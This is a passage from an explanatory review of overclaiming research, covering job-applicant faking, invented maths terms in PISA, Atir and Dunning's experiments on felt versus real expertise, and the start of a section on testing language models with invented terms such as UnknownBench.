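The researchers then "hired" everyone who had applied. The task was to give opinions on eight political propositions, four of them very obscure and one nonsensical. Each opinion earned an extra dollar, but workers were told not to look anything up and could say they didn't know enough to answer. People who had overclaimed more when applying gave opinions on more of the obscure propositions and were more likely to give one on the nonsensical proposition. Among people with equal scores in the research questionnaire, those who scored one point higher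 in the application had about 3.7 times the odds of giving an opinion on the nonsensical proposition. But the average increase between the two questionnaires was only 0.12 points, which corresponds to odds about 17% higher.

The researchers call these opinions deviant behavior. They also closely resemble the pseudo-opinions that pollsters collect, and someone who honestly thought they recognized the proposition would also have given an opinion. But the analysis controlled for earlier overclaiming, so a stable tendency to find names familiar should not explain much of the result. Overclaimers' opinions on the obscure propositions were no worse than other people's. The quality of the opinions depended instead on the workers' accuracy scores.

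*The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content* (Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller, 2022) avoided the problem of repetition by giving each person only one version. It randomly assigned 432 people recruited on German university campuses to answer honestly, to answer as if applying for a job in science journalism, or to answer as if they wanted to become psychotherapists. The general-knowledge questionnaire had 30 real items and 12 foils, such as "Randel herb". Bias was 1.14 standard deviations higher in the journalism group than in the honest group, and 0.89 higher in the psychotherapy group.

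These are large effects, but the difference between the two jobs was small (0.21). The researchers acknowledge that it was statistically significant only because they had predicted its direction and used a one-tailed test. Their study is much better evidence that people overclaim to get a job than that they adapt their claims to the job. The would-be therapists also scored 2.02 standard deviations higher than the honest group on traits that suit a psychotherapist. Bias rose less than this, so people apparently find it easier to fake empathy and calm than general knowledge.

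### Three invented mathematics concepts

The largest body of evidence comes from schools. In 2012, PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, included a questionnaire asking pupils how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, three of which were invented ("proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction"). Jerrim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 40,550 pupils in nine English-speaking countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. They left out other countries partly because an invented term may not be equally meaningless when translated.

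Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine countries, mostly by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Pupils from the most advantaged quarter of families overclaimed more than those from the least advantaged quarter, by almost 0.3 in New Zealand but by less than 0.15 in England, Canada, Ireland and Northern Ireland. In most countries, immigrants overclaimed more than pupils born there. The difference was 0.3 to 0.4 in New Zealand and Northern Ireland, but there was none in the United States. Average overclaiming was highest in the United States and Canada and lowest in Scotland, Ireland and Northern Ireland, and the two groups differed by more than 0.4. Which school pupils attended made very little difference.

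Pupils who overclaimed were also more confident in other ways. Jerrim and colleagues compared the quarter of pupils with the highest overclaiming scores to the quarter with the lowest. Two thirds of the high group were confident that they could calculate a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the low group. The high group scored more than 0.4 standard deviations higher on the full scale of mathematical confidence, even after the researchers controlled for test results, background and school. In the high group, 29% said they give up easily when they face a problem, compared with 47% of the low group. The high group was also more likely to agree that things were ideal at their school, by 74% to 64%.

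Carelessness doesn't explain this well. A pupil who ticked the same column all the way down would have agreed both that they give up easily and that they do more than people expect of them. Overclaimers agreed less with the first statement and more with the second. Overclaiming was also unrelated to how much effort pupils said they had put into the test (.01) and to truancy. A separate analysis of American pupils found that academically disengaged pupils overclaimed least. Carelessness may still matter in online studies. Dunlop's team removed 94 of their 500 online workers for failing attention checks, and suspected that this was why so few of the rest claimed to know any foils.

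Jerrim and colleagues think their checks also make it unlikely that pupils overclaimed to look good. That is harder to accept, since they conclude that overclaimers gave more socially desirable answers. For example, 70% of the high group said they would study a map if they didn't know the way to the zoo, compared with 57% of the low group. Pupils might answer like this because they wanted to seem capable or because they sincerely thought they were.

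Another difficulty is that "proper number" sounds real. An earlier version of the study, *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019), suggests that pupils may have confused it with the genuine concept "real number". High achievers were especially likely to claim to know it. In Ireland, the best quarter of pupils in mathematics appeared to overclaim 0.87 standard deviations more than the worst quarter. When the researchers allowed for differences in how groups responded to "proper number", the gap fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between rich and poor pupils also shrank in several countries, though it did not disappear.

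This supports the memory explanation, because the pupils with the most mathematics to misremember were the most likely to claim to know a foil that resembled a real term. It also shows how much one foil can distort a comparison when there are only three. Anyone relying on the first figure would have concluded that able pupils in Ireland boasted much more than weak ones.

Vonkova, Papajoanu and Stipek analyzed PISA data from 64 cultures in *Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Self-Reports Using the Overclaiming Technique* (2018) and found more overclaiming in countries with more corruption. Exaggeration was greatest in southern Europe and least in western Europe. The correlation with corruption doesn't show that dishonest pupils overclaim more, because corrupt countries differ from others in many ways, including their schools and languages.

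### Is overclaiming dishonest?

The evidence has weakened the case for vanity and carelessness. Vanity may contribute, but the link between overclaiming and narcissism is too unreliable to use an overclaiming score as a measure of narcissism. Carelessness probably adds some false alarms without producing the main patterns. Deliberate faking has the best experimental support, but only where people have something to gain. In ordinary anonymous studies, mistaken familiarity seems the most plausible main explanation, partly because the other explanations fit those results poorly. Curiosity may be one source of this mistaken familiarity, though the findings conflict.

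A person is lying only if they don't believe what they are saying, and a false alarm doesn't show what they believe. So it's unfair to call people dishonest because they claimed a foil in an anonymous questionnaire. The 2019 version of the PISA study called the high-scoring pupils "bullshitters", whereas the 2023 version says only that they overclaim. The milder word is more accurate, since a pupil who ticks "proper number" may be thinking of real numbers.

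It is more reasonable to call overclaiming dishonest when a group overclaims much more in job applications than in other settings, because their knowledge hasn't changed. Even then, the score is a poor guide to any one applicant's honesty. Among the firefighters, it correlated .24 with the social desirability scale, so the two measures shared only about 6% of their variation. Rejecting applicants for claiming to know an invented item would therefore risk punishing some of them for a faulty memory.

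## Feeling expert makes people claim more: experiments from 2015 to 2025

Mistaken familiarity may come from people's self-image as well as their memory. Someone who can't remember whether they have met the term "annualized credit" may assume they have because they follow finance. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested this idea in two sets of experiments, published in 2015 and 2025. The first paper, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, contains five studies, with 570 participants in total according to Fradera's *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (2015).

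### Separating felt knowledge from real knowledge

In Studies 1a and 1b, people who felt expert in personal finance claimed to know more of the invented terms. But people who think they know a lot about finance often do, and real knowledge might produce the same result by giving them more terms to confuse with the invented ones. According to The Irish Times' *Your Money*, real knowledge did predict overclaiming in this research.

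The researchers therefore asked whether self-perceived expertise still predicted overclaiming among people with the same actual knowledge. It did, in both studies. One way to express such a comparison is a partial correlation. If S is self-perceived expertise, O is overclaiming and K is actual knowledge, the correlation between S and O with K held constant is

r(SO·K) = [r(SO) − r(SK) × r(OK)] / √([1 − r(SK)²] × [1 − r(OK)²])

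Suppose, for example, that S and O correlate .40, and S and K correlate .50. If O and K correlate only .20, the partial correlation between S and O, controlling for K, is .35, so actual knowledge explains little of the link. If O and K correlate .60, the partial correlation falls to .14, and actual knowledge explains most of the link.

This control depends on how well the test measures real knowledge. If real knowledge were the only reason S and O correlate, and it correlated .60 with S and .50 with O, then S and O would correlate .30. Controlling for scores on a perfect test would reduce this to zero, but a test whose scores correlate .80 with real knowledge would leave a partial correlation of .13. A weak link could therefore survive the control just because the test is imperfect, though a strong one probably could not.

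Neither the abstract nor the press release gives an effect size, but the number of participants puts a lower limit on it. With 100 people, as in the finance experiment, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant. At .20, the two measures share only 4% of their variation. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

The finance result may also arise because some people tend to give themselves high ratings, whether the item is finance, inflation or pre-rated stocks. Fradera reports that the link remained after controlling for people's confidence in their general knowledge, which should remove much of this tendency.

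Study 2 compared fields, including biology, and found that people who thought they knew a lot about a field overclaimed specifically in that field. Someone who just likes high numbers, or who brags about everything, should overclaim equally about biology and philosophy. This doesn't contradict the 2003 finding that people who overclaim in one category tend to overclaim in others, because a person can have a general tendency to overclaim and still do it more in fields they think they know well.

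However, Study 2 does not rule out memory as an explanation. The invented biology terms included "meta-toxin" and "retroplex", and Fradera points out that someone who knows "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex" might find these familiar. People who feel expert in biology have probably read more biology, so they would know more real words that resemble the invented ones.

Fradera's headline says that experts are especially prone to overclaiming, which goes further than the main result. The studies linked overclaiming to how much expertise people felt they had. OBHDP (2024), a summary of later work by the same team, reports that true expertise modestly protects against overclaiming.

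### Warning people about the fakes

Study 3 tested whether self-perceived experts are just showing off. According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, half of the participants received a warning about made-up terms. Those warned were more willing to answer "never heard of it" and overclaimed less overall, but the link between feeling expert and overclaiming remained intact.

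The unchanged link counts against showing off as the main explanation, but the study was too small to rule out that it contributed. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 49 participants were warned. Even if the unwarned group also had 49 people, the study would have missed a drop in the correlation from .5 to .2 more than half the time.

### From a view of oneself to a claim

The researchers propose that people infer whether they know a term partly from what they remember when they see it and partly from how much they think they know about the subject. Atir told the Association for Psychological Science that people's ratings of a biological term depend partly on how much they think they know about biology. In PRI's *Why we're all overconfident* (2015), Dunning said people judge from "pre-existing notions they have about themselves". PRI gives the example of a person who thinks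 they are an expert on politics and so says they have heard of senators who don't exist.

This way of judging is sensible for real terms. Suppose a finance term feels vaguely familiar 60% of the time if someone has met it before, and 30% of the time if they have not. The feeling then doubles the odds that they have met the term. A confident person who believes they have met 80% of all finance terms starts with odds of 4 to 1, and the feeling raises these to 8 to 1, or 89%. A modest person who believes they have met 30% starts with odds of 3 to 7 and ends at 6 to 7, or 46%. The same feeling should therefore lead the confident person to conclude that they know the term and the modest person to hesitate.

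Now suppose a warning persuades both people that a fifth of the terms on the list are invented. The confident person's starting estimate falls from 80% to 64%, and the modest person's from 30% to 24%. The vague feeling again doubles each person's odds.

| Estimated chance of having met a vaguely familiar term | Confident person | Modest person |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 89% | 46% |
| Warned that a fifth of the terms are invented | 78% | 39% |

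Both become more cautious, but the gap between them hardly changes, as in Study 3. The numbers are only an illustration, and people probably don't do this arithmetic while filling in a questionnaire. But the example shows that people who honestly rely on their view of themselves would respond to a warning in roughly the way the participants did.

The experiments also show why it is a mistake to infer from general expertise that one knows a particular term. Knowing a lot about finance raises the chance that a person has met a given finance term only if the term exists. The chance of having met an invented term is zero, however much the person knows. In signal detection terms, feeling expert lowers the threshold at which familiarity leads to a claim of knowledge. This does little harm when every item is real, but much more when some are invented.

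### An easy geography quiz

All of this evidence comes from people who already felt more or less expert and who may have differed in many other ways. In Study 4, the researchers tried to change how expert people felt. They randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a difficult quiz about very obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz then rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other two groups did.

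Next, everyone rated how familiar they were with a list of US places. Some were real, such as Philadelphia and the National Mall in Washington, and a few were invented, such as "Cashmere, Oregon". People in all three groups recognized the real places. Those who took the easy quiz were the most likely to claim to know the invented ones.

Without the group that took no quiz, we could not tell whether the easy quiz had raised claims or the hard quiz had lowered them. Comparing the groups shows that the easy quiz raised them. The results from the hard-quiz group also show that thinking about American geography is not enough to raise claims.

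Random assignment also addresses the memory explanation better than any statistical control can. A quiz about famous cities doesn't give people years of half-remembered place names, and people who already had them should have been spread evenly across the groups. Some participants may well have been thinking of Cashmere in Washington State, a real town one state away from the invented Cashmere, but there is no reason to expect that most of them were in the easy-quiz group.

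The number of participants again gives only a rough minimum for the size of the effect. If the finance experiment used 100 of the 570 participants, the three quiz groups had at most about 157 people each. With groups that large, the easy-quiz group would have had to differ from the others by at least about 0.2 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant, and by more if the groups were smaller. The observed effect was therefore probably not trivial, but the true effect could be smaller.

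The real places on the list make it hard to separate a change in accuracy from a change in bias. If nearly everyone knows Philadelphia, the hit rate is already close to its maximum in every group. When only false alarms rise, d′ falls, as if the easy quiz had made people worse at telling real places from invented ones. The more natural reading is that the quiz lowered their threshold for claiming to know a place. Adding moderately obscure real towns to the list would show this directly, because claims to know those towns should rise along with the false alarms.

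Study 4 shows that an easy quiz makes people feel more expert and overclaim more, but not that feeling expert causes the overclaiming. That is the most obvious explanation, though success at a quiz can also improve people's mood or make them more willing to guess. And people who have just told a researcher that they know a lot about geography may feel awkward about not recognizing a town, much like Sturgis and Smith's respondents who had just said they were interested in politics.

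### Familiar and obscure lists

As people fill in an overclaiming questionnaire, they find out whether they recognize each of the real terms. *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2025) examined how this affects their answers by varying the real terms that appeared alongside invented ones.

In a finance example from OBHDP (2025), a summary from the journal that published the work, people were more likely to claim to know invented terms when the surrounding terms were well known. The invented terms included "rule of dividend yield" and "reversed index". They appeared among well-known terms such as bond, debt and annuity in one version, and among lesser-known ones such as hurdle rate and realized volatility in another. The researchers found support for the effect and for their explanation of it across seven studies in various contexts.

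People claimed to know more foils when the real terms on the list were familiar, even though a foil like "reversed index" ought to stand out more next to "bond" and "debt" than among obscure terms. If people judged each term by comparing it with its neighbors, they would claim fewer foils on the familiar list. Apparently the familiar terms have another effect that outweighs this contrast.

The researchers think that familiar terms change how much people believe they know about a subject. A person who recognizes bond, debt and annuity concludes that they know a fair amount about finance, and so probably know "reversed index" as well. The same person recognizes little on the obscure list, decides that finance is not their subject, and is more willing to admit that they don't know the made-up term.

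OBHDP reports that self-inference of this kind mediates the effect, meaning that the list influences overclaiming through people's view of their own knowledge. A typical mediation analysis begins by checking that the list changes this view. Then it checks whether, among people who saw the same list, those who think they know more also claim more foils. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part that the analysis attributes to self-perception. Whatever remains is the direct effect:

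total effect = direct effect + (effect of list on self-rating × link between self-rating and claims)

For example, suppose the familiar list raises people's ratings of their own finance knowledge by 0.8 points. Suppose also that, on either list, each extra point of self-rated knowledge goes with a rating for the foils that is 0.25 points higher. The indirect effect is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. If ratings of the foils differ by 0.30 between the lists in total, self-perception accounts for two thirds of the difference. (These numbers are again made up.)

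The weak point of any such analysis is the link between self-rating and claims. The researchers choose who sees which list, so they can say that the list changed self-ratings, but they don't control how highly people who saw the same list rate themselves. Someone to whom everything seems a little familiar will probably rate themselves highly and also claim more foils, even if neither causes the other. That would inflate the 0.25 and therefore the indirect effect. The order of the questions also matters. If people rate their knowledge after seeing the foils, thinking that they recognize "reversed index" could itself make them feel more knowledgeable.

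Study 4 partly compensates for this, since the easy quiz raised self-perceived expertise before people saw any of the foils. The lists complement the quiz by showing that an ordinary questionnaire can also make people feel more expert, without anyone trying to flatter them.

### Could easy items raise claims in another way?

People may also use familiar items to infer what the rest of the questionnaire contains. Someone who has just seen bond, debt and annuity could reasonably suppose that the researchers are asking about common terms, and that "reversed index" is therefore probably a term most adults have come across. In the arithmetic above, this inference about the list raises the starting estimate from, say, 30% to 50%, just as an inference about one's own knowledge would, so the ratings of the foils can't show which inference people made. The easy quiz has the same ambiguity, because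 people who have just answered questions about famous cities may expect the next list to contain famous places.

A list of obscure terms might also make it easier to say no, because people have already answered "never heard of it" several times by the time they reach the foil. On a list of familiar terms, the foil may be the first item they have to admit they don't know. The polls on the fictitious Public Affairs Act showed how much it matters whether people feel free to say they don't know.

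This explanation and self-inference predict different responses to foils from another field. If people get into the habit of saying yes, a run of well-known finance terms should raise claims to know the biology foil "meta-toxin" about as much as claims to know "reversed index". If they are inferring how much they know about finance, claims to know "meta-toxin" should rise much less. Study 2's results favor self-inference here, because feeling expert in a field went with overclaiming in that field in particular. The geography quiz also fits the habit explanation poorly, since answering quiz questions is different from repeatedly ticking a box for "familiar".

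Self-inference therefore seems likely to be a cause of overclaiming, since two quite different kinds of experiment support it. Its share of the effect is much less clear, mainly because inferences about the list would produce many of the same results.

Whichever mechanism is responsible, the rate at which people claim foils depends on the real items next to them, which matters when comparing questionnaires. If a researcher surrounds invented finance terms with household words and invented biology terms with specialist ones, people may appear to overclaim more about finance even if they are no more inclined to. The effect could also arise outside research. OBHDP warns managers and employees against relying on intuition about what they know, and in a meeting full of familiar business terms, people might not notice that they don't know one of them. Introductory courses may have a similar effect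 because they teach students to recognize a field's basic terms. *Learning More Than You Can Know* found more overclaiming after a first class in finance.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

FORRT's *Psychological Science*, a list of attempts to repeat findings from that journal, includes one replication of the 2015 article and marks it as successful. The entry doesn't specify which of the five studies the replication repeated, so it is unclear whether it tested the causal claim, as the geography quiz did, or only confirmed the correlation found with the finance questionnaire.

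Paulhus and Bruce's 1990 pilot and the survey of overconfident German students also support the correlation. Neither study changed people's sense of their own expertise, so the causal claim depends mostly on experiments by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning.

Experiments designed like the geography quiz often fail to replicate. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covers 176 replications by graduate students in a Stanford methods course, 80 of them of articles from Psychological Science. About half succeeded. The average success score was 65% for designs in which the same people experience every condition, but only 36% for designs that compare different people, as the quiz experiment does. It was also 36% for experiments that use a single stimulus or manipulation in each condition, such as one easy quiz.

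These figures are probably too pessimistic for Study 4. Many of the students had small budgets, and about half moved online an experiment that was originally run in person. Studies with open data also did somewhat better, and Atir and colleagues made the data and materials for Study 4 public. The seven studies of 2025 give the finding more support because they found a related effect in several settings, although the same three researchers ran them. An independent team could test the causal claim most directly by repeating the quiz with a larger sample and adding a group that takes an easy quiz on an unrelated subject. If that group also claims to know Cashmere, Oregon, then success or good mood causes at least part of the effect that the researchers attribute to feeling expert in geography.

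## Whether knowing more protects people: real experts and new students, 2024 and 2025

The 2015 experiments were mainly about people who *felt* expert, so they did not settle whether real experts overclaim more than other people. The British Psychological Society, in a common misreading, took them to mean that experts "have a particular vulnerability that puts them at risk of overclaiming". In 2024, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning took up the question of whether real experts overclaim more.

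### Felt and real expertise

In Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2024), Atir and Dunning write that feeling like an expert is "often uncorrelated with being one". People also base their sense of expertise on how much their peers know, how prestigious their education was and how familiar the words in a question look.

How much people think they know is probably at least weakly correlated with how much they actually know. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, people who scored higher on a knowledge test were also more confident in their answers (a correlation of .26). *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* compared experts with novices in history, medicine, physics and psychology. The experts rated their own ignorance a little under 0.6 standard deviations lower than the novices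 did.

This overlap causes trouble if feeling expert raises overclaiming and real knowledge lowers it. A study that measures only real knowledge then picks up both effects at once:

r(KO) = β(K) + r(SK) × β(S)

β(K) is the effect of real knowledge on overclaiming among people who feel equally expert, and β(S) is the effect of feeling expert among people who know equally much. Suppose β(K) is −.15 and β(S) is .40. If real and felt expertise correlate at .26, the correlation between knowledge and overclaiming is −.05. If they correlate at .60, it is +.09, so knowledge seems to make people overclaim slightly more, even though its protective effect is the same in both cases. This could be why real knowledge went with more overclaiming in the 2015 research and with less in the later work.

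### Seventeen studies, doctors and professors

Atir and colleagues found that the more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim to know invented terms from it. Part of the evidence is an internal meta-analysis, which pooled 17 of the researchers' own studies. Pooling makes small effects easier to detect. In the finance experiment, which had 100 people, a correlation had to be about .20 to be statistically significant, but across 17 studies of that size it would have to be only about .05. However, pooling can't correct a weakness that the studies share. For example, if the knowledge tests were short or unreliable, knowledge would seem to protect people less than it really does.

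The team also compared experts with students, without relying on a short test to measure expertise. Practicing doctors were less likely than pre-medical students to claim to know the invented drug "mebamectin" or the invented condition "acute diatresia". Professors of developmental psychology claimed less knowledge of made-up psychological terms than their undergraduates did.

The result for mebamectin counts against the idea that people overclaim simply because they know many similar words. The name resembles ivermectin, a real drug against parasites, which doctors are more likely to know than students are. If knowing similar words were the only cause, the doctors should have overclaimed more than the students.

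Malina (2025), in *WSB’s Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that even among physicians, about 39% in one study claimed to know at least one invented medical term. That figure depends heavily on how many invented terms, or foils, the list contained. If people had an independent 10% chance of claiming each of five foils, 41% would claim at least one. In a finance study with three foils, 91% of respondents claimed at least one and 60% claimed all three. The physicians look much more careful, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two groups saw different lists.

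Doctors may also have been more careful before they studied medicine, or they may have learned on the job that pretending to know a drug is dangerous. Atir and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that manipulated expertise, and its results also supported the conclusion that real knowledge protects against overclaiming.

According to Harvard Business Review, this modest protection is smaller than the push that people get from feeling expert.

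Real expertise protected people most when they also felt expert. This may be partly because people who feel ignorant claim few foils to begin with, so expertise has little overclaiming to reduce. The table below illustrates this with the bell curves of signal detection theory. In both rows, real knowledge makes foils seem 0.3 standard deviations less familiar, but the person who feels expert has a much lower threshold for claiming to know something.

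| | Foils claimed without real knowledge | Foils claimed with real knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels like a novice | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Feels like an expert | 40% | 29% | 11 points |

Knowledgeable people who feel like experts still claim to know far more nonexistent terms than ignorant people who feel like novices. By these numbers, a modest self-image would prevent more overclaiming than real knowledge does, though it would also lead people to deny knowing some real terms.

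### Recognizing a term at once or thinking it over

Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judge more automatically whether they know a term, and that more automatic judgments go with less false familiarity and more accurate recognition. People who know less are more likely to deliberate, and the researchers suggest that deliberating may lead to false familiarity. A pre-medical student who thinks about "mebamectin" for a while might remember ivermectin, then a lecture on parasites, and end up fairly sure that the lecture mentioned mebamectin.

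An expert has good reason to quickly reject a term they don't recognize. Suppose a list contains 100 real drugs and 100 invented ones. A doctor immediately recognizes 95 of the real drugs and none of the invented ones, so only 5 of the 105 unfamiliar names (about 5%) are real. A student who recognizes 40 of the real drugs and none of the invented ones is left with 160 unfamiliar names, of which 60 (38%) are real. The student therefore has more reason than the doctor to wonder whether an unfamiliar name is a real drug they have forgotten.

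Dunning's research on scientific headlines suggests something similar. In a talk printed by Dunning and Patton, he describes showing one group statements such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" and another group the reverse. Only one statement in each pair can be true, so "true" answers should average 50%, but people answered "true" well over half the time. Those who did better on a science quiz were somewhat better at spotting true statements, but Dunning says their "real superpower" was rejecting false ones. An invented term is probably harder to reject than a false headline, because it may not contradict anything the reader knows.

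The finding about automatic judgment is a correlation, so it doesn't show that deliberating causes false familiarity. People may deliberate because a term already seems vaguely familiar. In the German survey about invented organizations, people who took longer were less likely to give an opinion. The two results are compatible if thinking has different effects on different questions. People can quickly decide whether an Environmental Court sounds like a good idea, but searching their memory for a drug gives them time to form associations. Asking novices to answer quickly would help settle whether deliberation causes false familiarity. If it does, they should claim fewer foils.

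### What a first course does

An introductory course gives students some knowledge to draw on when they deliberate. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students from a control class. The finance students said they were more familiar with invented finance terms. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with an incentive attached, which makes it less likely that they were only rating themselves generously.

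The Psychology and Law class, in which 83% of students expressed some knowledge of invented concepts after the course, produced the same result. Both this class and the comparison class had answered questions about such concepts at the beginning of the semester. Some students may have remembered the names, but that should have affected both classes.

Overclaiming was still higher among the Psychology and Law students two years later. Dunning says the researchers contacted as many people from the two classes as they could and found that "some of that residue remained". The size of the lasting effect is uncertain, because students who reply to a former instructor's survey may be those who liked the subject best. But the excitement of having finished a course evidently doesn't explain all of the overclaiming.

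Students who choose to take finance may differ from those who don't. Two further experiments avoided this problem by assigning training at random. Participants imagined themselves in a consulting job and received introductory training on either GPS or another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms.

They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on a test of it. This matters more in practice than their confidence about invented terms, because people at work come across real terms they haven't learned far more often than made-up ones. A consultant with one afternoon of GPS training could easily take on a question that the training did not prepare them for.

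Atir and Dunning found two reasons for the effect. Introductory teaching makes people feel more expert in the field, which by itself raises overclaiming. It also gives them a schema, a basic mental outline of the subject, into which they can fit a plausible but wrong interpretation of an unknown term. Someone who has just learned that lenders quote interest as a yearly rate can take "annualized credit" to mean the yearly cost of a loan. Someone who has never heard of annualized rates would find the term harder to interpret.

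The schema explanation resembles Schuman and Presser's account of opinions on obscure laws. Guessing a meaning from a name is a good way to learn vocabulary, but it becomes overclaiming when people forget that they guessed. The students were confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, which suggests that at least some of them had forgotten they were guessing.

In a classroom, it is hard to tell whether students overclaim because they feel more expert or because they have learned a schema, an outline of the field, since the same lectures produce both. Different kinds of foils, or invented terms, could help separate the two. Students who feel more expert should claim to know more of any terms that seem to belong to the field, including a theorem with an invented surname, whereas students relying on a schema should mainly claim more terms with parts that a beginner can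 interpret.

### How sure experts are of their wrong answers

Experts who know the limits of their knowledge should claim to know fewer invented terms, and they should also be less sure of their answers when they are wrong. The review *Are experts overconfident?* notes that some researchers find experts overconfident and others find them underconfident. It also distinguishes several meanings of overconfidence, such as predicting too narrow a range of outcomes and overestimating the chance that one's judgments are correct.

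Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, asked participants questions about climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and had them rate how certain they were of each answer. Dinerstein (2024), in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, quotes some of the questions, including one about whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, though many people who use statistics think it does.

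Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall and more confident in their correct answers. But they were also at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong answers. These results can seem contradictory without an example.

| | Answers correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
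| Nonexpert | 50% | 76% | 70% | 73% | 23 points |

Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. The imaginary expert is much less overconfident than the nonexpert, mainly because the expert gets more answers right. But the expert is more confident than the nonexpert when wrong. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains the real results the same way.

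Han and Dunning also used a measure called Murphy's resolution, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, a researcher groups a person's answers by how confident they were and compares the share correct in each group with the share correct overall:

resolution = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (cⱼ − c)²

N is the total number of answers and c is the share that are correct; nⱼ and cⱼ are the same quantities for group j. Someone might be 90% confident in half of their answers and 70% confident in the other half, and get 80% right overall. Their resolution is 0.01 if 90% of the first half and 70% of the second are correct, but zero if 80% of each half is correct. They aren't overconfident on average in either case, but their confidence only helps people tell which answers to trust in the first case.

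Experts had low resolution, much like nonexperts. Their low score counts less against them because people who are usually right have less room to score well. Resolution cannot exceed c × (1 − c), where c is the share of questions a person answers correctly, so the maximum is 0.25 for someone who gets half the questions right and 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right.

The result for wrong answers is more worrying, but the comparison is uneven because experts and nonexperts get different questions wrong. Experts' mistakes will tend to be on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer, like the one about p = 0.03, where anyone might feel sure. However, Dinerstein reports that after allowing for the difficulty of the questions, experts were no longer better calibrated and were more overconfident than ordinary citizens. Defining experts by years of experience instead of titles and degrees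 made no difference.

These results are consistent with those for doctors and professors. Experts may believe they have learned the correct answer to a quiz question, and a common misconception feels like knowledge, but nobody has taught doctors about mebamectin. Expertise can therefore help people notice that a term is missing from their memory without helping them notice that something they remember is wrong.

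### Between the first class and the profession

The experiment by Atir and colleagues and the GPS experiments both changed what people knew, but they had opposite results. One likely explanation is that overclaiming rises as people begin to learn a subject and falls once they know it thoroughly.

The earlier equation shows how this could happen. Learning lowers overclaiming directly (−.15) but also raises it by making people feel more expert (.40). With those numbers, the two effects cancel out if each unit of real knowledge raises felt expertise by 0.375 units. Learning increases overclaiming when felt expertise grows faster than that, so knowledge would start to protect people once their confidence grew more slowly.

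Confidence seems to grow fastest early in learning. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, 756 participants judged 12 claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values. Those with three correct answers were already more than 50% confident on average, and those with seven or more were about 80% confident. People with seven correct answers were therefore nearly as confident as those who did better, though they still had much to learn. The survey measured confidence but included no invented terms, so it supports only one part of the explanation.

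A schema may make the early rise steeper. A beginner knows enough of the outline of finance to interpret "annualized credit" but hasn't met enough real finance terms to find it odd that this one is unfamiliar. The able pupils who claimed to know "proper number" in the PISA survey may have been in the same position, since a good 15-year-old mathematics student still knows much less than a mathematician.

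But none of these studies measures the whole curve within one field. The finance and GPS studies compared people who had some teaching with people who had none, and the comparisons of doctors and professors used students as the least experienced group. The fields also differ, so combining the results into one curve requires assuming that finance students would develop as medical students do.

The 17 pooled studies found less overclaiming among people who knew more, but that doesn't rule out the curve. If people at five increasing levels of knowledge claimed 20%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the foils, a straight line fitted to those figures would slope downward and hide the initial rise from 20% to 40%. To find the peak, researchers would need to test a wide range of people on the same list of foils, from those who have never studied the subject to those who practice it. Following the same students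 for years would be better still, because people who stay in a field may have been less prone to overclaiming from the start.

The missing part of the curve also affects how to interpret the claim that expertise protects people. Pre-medical students and psychology undergraduates may be near the peak of overclaiming, in which case almost any expert would look restrained by comparison. Doctors could claim to know fewer invented drugs than those students do and still claim more than people who have never studied biology.

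## The first tests of language models with invented terms, people and papers

It is hard to find out what a language model doesn't know, because its training text is too large for anyone to check every fact against it, and companies often keep it private. In 2023, AI researchers began to get around this problem as psychologists had, by asking about things that don't exist. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, reasoned that a model can't have learned about a concept they had just made up.

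Earlier research had used invented words for a different purpose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the model a definition of the made-up word "Gigamuru" and asked for a sentence that used it. Because the prompt supplied the definition, the test measured whether GPT-3 could learn a new word, not whether it would claim to know one already.

### Made-up names in ordinary questions

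UnknownBench, a test built by Liu and colleagues, has three sets of questions. For one set, they put names from an online fantasy name generator into question templates about animals, food, sports, countries, medicines and other things. This set has 2,078 questions about invented things and 2,072 about real ones. For another, they replaced a random noun in each of 3,000 real questions with an invented name. The last set came from other researchers and contains questions with false premises, such as why the sun orbits the moon. Answering such a question is a mistake but not overclaiming, because the sun and the moon exist.

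The researchers checked by hand that the questions they had constructed were unanswerable. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words that signal abstention, apology or denial. GPT-4, the best model they tested, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions.

Each set also had answerable questions, so we can apply the formulas from the human questionnaire. In the table below, we count any reply other than a refusal as a claim to know.

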